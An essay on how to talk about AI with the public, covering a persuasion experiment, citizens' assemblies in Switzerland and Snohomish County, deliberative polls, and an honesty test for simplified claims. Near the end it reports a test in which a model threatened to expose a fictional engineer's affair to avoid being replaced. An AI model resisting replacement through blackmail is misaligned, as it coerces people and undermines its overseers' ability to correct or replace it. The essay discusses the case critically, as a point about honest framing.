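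In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how people react when a campaign openly says it wants to persuade them. The researchers recruited 1,800 people in Britain in February 2026 and another 1,800 in the United States in March. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to get in touch.

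The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign was meant to inform people or persuade them, and whether it used a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. About 450 people in each country read each of the four versions. The table shows how each of the two details changed people's answers, mostly on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| What people rated | Persuading, not informing: US | UK | Chatbot, not human: US | UK |
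|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to their freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Bad opinion of the organization | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* | −0.23 | +0.02* | −0.03* |

The largest effect was on the feeling of threat. American answers to that question had a standard deviation of 1.70, so the effect in the same units as the fear-appeal experiments is:

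0.87 / 1.70 ≈ 0.51

This is well above the average effect of 0.29 for frightening health messages. Admitting an intention to persuade therefore seems to hurt the speaker's case before the audience has heard any arguments.

However, people were nearly as willing to talk to the persuaders as to the informers. The difference was small on average in Britain, and in the United States it narrowly missed statistical significance. The published figures imply that in Britain a stated wish to persuade lowered willingness by about 0.43 points with a human campaigner and hardly at all with a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to react especially badly to a persuasive chatbot. Instead, the drops in willingness from facing a chatbot and from facing a persuader added up in the United States, and in Britain their combined effect was less than their sum.

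The experiment described campaigners and chatbots to participants rather than having them meet one, and people may be more forgiving of a pleasant person at the door than of a description of one. Participants also rated the issues above 6 out of 7 in importance, on average, and reactance tends to grow with importance. Few Americans rank AI among their main concerns, so a campaign about AI might provoke less of it. A group that warns about AI should still be cautious about using a chatbot to deliver its warnings.

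If people dislike persuasion but tolerate information, as the study suggests, campaigners may be tempted to call their persuasion information. That would probably work until someone noticed, and then the complaint about hidden views would be fair. In his talk for the futurist institute IEET, Dvorsky advises speakers to inform and not persuade. Following that advice is honest only if the speaker would be content with a well-informed listener who still disagrees. Many campaigners wouldn't be, and they would do better to say so.

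### Asking the public what it wants

Some researchers and campaigners think communicators should start by asking people what they want from AI, rather than by looking for the right message. People would need enough time, expert help and influence to make their answers worthwhile. Polls can't provide this. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only broad indicators of how people may judge a proposal.

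The usual method is a citizens' assembly. According to *Citizens' Assemblies* (Wichowsky, 2026), 30 to 150 people typically hear from experts, discuss the evidence in small groups, and then draft and vote on recommendations for a government body. Organizers choose the members partly by lottery so that they aren't mostly people who already go to meetings. A deliberative poll is similar, but its main product is a survey taken before and after the discussion rather than recommendations.

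Supporters have large ambitions for citizen deliberation. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* campaigns to put it "at the heart of international AI governance". In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the political party Fine Gael.

The boldest proposal is in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. They want an assembly that represents humanity, independent of AI companies and governments, to help slow AI down. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who stops trusting the others will settle for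 the hare. Companies and governments might likewise slow down together if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Inspectors hired by the companies can't provide that trust, so Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides find credible.

The US and Chinese governments might not believe a randomly chosen group of people. So far, assemblies on AI have been much more modest.

#### Forty people in Switzerland

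In November 2025 the AI center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the center wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 said they could attend for four days. It chose 40 of those 177 by a lottery weighted to give people from underrepresented groups a better chance.

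The lottery corrected some biases. Of the 177 volunteers, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of the survey respondents and 38% of the final group. But only about 2.5% of the people who received a letter were in the draw, and weighting can't show what the rest would have thought.

On the first day, the center's Marcel Salathé explained the history of AI, how it works, and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two MPs spoke about regulation, data security and digital sovereignty (a country's control over its own data and technology). More experts answered questions the next day. The members then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, and a label for human-made work.

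Members of the assembly seem to have worried about control without a film or a slogan to prompt them. In the survey beforehand, 63% were very concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were very concerned about jobs. The members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but they did not propose a treaty to halt its development.

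In an exit survey, 39 of the 40 gave their opinions, and on average they said they now saw AI more favorably. They also rated the organizers as very neutral. No public body had promised to do anything with the proposals, and the organizers describe them as a basis for further discussion.

#### A county near Seattle

Snohomish County, in Washington State, gave its assembly a clearer way to influence policy. Reporters had obtained thousands of pages of chat logs showing how officials in the city of Everett used ChatGPT, and the county council wanted advice on its own use of AI. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that the nonprofit Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and that 40 residents began work in May 2026. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives the number as 40, but Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's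 AI policies*, counted 29. If eleven people dropped out, those who stayed may have been unusually keen.

The members received $500 each for three weekends. They heard from experts in law, technology and government, and debated subjects ranging from biased software to whether the county could replace its staff with AI. A proposal needed 80% support to pass, so six of the 29 members could block it. Members passed 35 of more than 50 proposals. They wanted humans to make all final decisions, a new board to oversee AI, and a clear warning whenever a resident is talking to a machine.

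Sanford reports no before-and-after survey, but quotes members whose views shifted in opposite directions. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, joined to help the county make the most of AI and left thinking more about fairness. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all. She came to understand other people's reasons and concluded that stopping was "completely not an option".

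Moralez's remark may just have been realistic, since the county already used some AI. But the focus groups on GM food had asked why anyone needed it, and an assembly that can discuss only *how* to use a technology can't ask that question.

Council member Jared Mead said he probably couldn't get every recommendation through but would be disappointed if the council filed them away. In July the council recognized the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but that didn't make the recommendations law. The notice for New America's event on the assembly in November gives the number of recommendations but mentions no county rule resulting from them.

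### Cost, numbers and control

Assemblies are expensive and difficult to scale, and they can let some voices be heard more than others, according to a *Science* article quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Paying each of roughly 260 million American adults the $500 that Snohomish paid would cost $130 billion, not counting venues. So an assembly can't replace explaining AI to everybody else. The *Science* researchers tested an AI mediator that summarized group discussions, and participants preferred its summaries to human-written ones. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite their own earlier finding that people are less willing to join a discussion when AI runs it.

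Small numbers are a problem if someone treats the result as a poll. Suppose that half the population holds some opinion. In a perfectly random group of 40, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.155

The margin of error is more than 15 percentage points in either direction, and real assemblies aren't perfectly random. Supporters answer that members are there to work through trade-offs, as jurors do, and that people don't object to juries because 12 is a small sample. But a jury decides the case, while these assemblies could only advise.

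Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India in November 2025, on AI agents that carry out tasks for users. Outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial ones with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. The companies taking part included Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Cohere said the results underscored the importance of what it was already focusing on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the findings and praises public consultation, but names no product that the consultation changed.

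Governments can be as slow to respond as companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people. The same month, the state's governor set up a group of industry, privacy and civil-rights experts to rework the law in private, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the group's proposal became the basis for the bill that replaced the law. Because the group's meetings were closed, outsiders can't tell whether it looked at what the 254 people had said.

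The hardest objection to answer is that an assembly's organizers control the briefing. They pick the question, the experts and the order in which the experts speak. Jessica Rhodes, a member in Snohomish, complained that the organizers had been "very dismissive" of concerns about AI's effect on the environment. The director of Civic Genius replied that they had to keep to the question the council needed answered. The objection is hard to answer because both positions are reasonable.

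In Switzerland, an AI center hosted the members, paid part of the bill and supplied the main speaker. The members left with a warmer view of AI, and their proposals included lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL named as an example. Nothing suggests that anyone cheated, and the members may well have been right. But a skeptic would want to know what the same 40 people would think after a briefing from Soares.

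The drift toward optimism has appeared outside Switzerland too. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier deliberative polls made people more optimistic about AI. They studied one that Stanford ran with Meta. Perhaps people like AI more when they understand it, or perhaps the events' funders choose topics on which AI looks useful. Organizers could find out by giving two randomly chosen groups different briefings, one from enthusiasts and one from critics, and comparing the results.

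A speaker who favors asking the public also has to accept the answer. Someone who hopes for a worldwide halt to AI development may find that the public asks for a label for human-made art instead.

### A test for simplified claims

Most explanations will still take place in five minutes, without experts or a lottery, so the speaker will have to leave things out. A good test of those omissions is whether the speaker would be content for the listener to read the full version afterwards. Speakers can answer that honestly before they begin, whereas Yudkowsky's test of the whole story requires the writer to guess how the reader would feel.

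The Center for AI Safety's guide makes two plain claims, that many experts expect AIs far smarter than people soon and that there is a good chance people won't be able to control them. A listener who reads further will find that other experts expect slower progress, that "a good chance" covers a huge range of estimates, and that there is no agreed way to calculate it. None of this contradicts the claims, though the second would be better with "some of them think" in front of it, because the Center states it as a fact. A speaker who also admits that experts disagree, as the guide advises, can give listeners a reading list without worrying that it will undermine the claims.

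Another claim is that "AIs have already blackmailed people to avoid being switched off." The best-known case was a test in which researchers at Anthropic let a model read the emails of an invented company. The emails revealed that a fictional engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose him. The speaker would probably prefer that the listener didn't look this up, so the claim fails.

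A few more words would fix it: "In a test with made-up emails, an AI tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to replace it." This is still alarming, but the listener can now ask whether the AI would do the same outside a test.

The test catches bad faith, but a speaker with a bad forecast can still pass it, because people are often content to let others read arguments that they have misjudged themselves. The test is also too easy if "the full version" means only the facts about AI, since campaigners write about their audiences too. A parent who has just heard a vivid story about a child and a chatbot might reasonably want to read Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to tell such stories no matter how rare the harm is.
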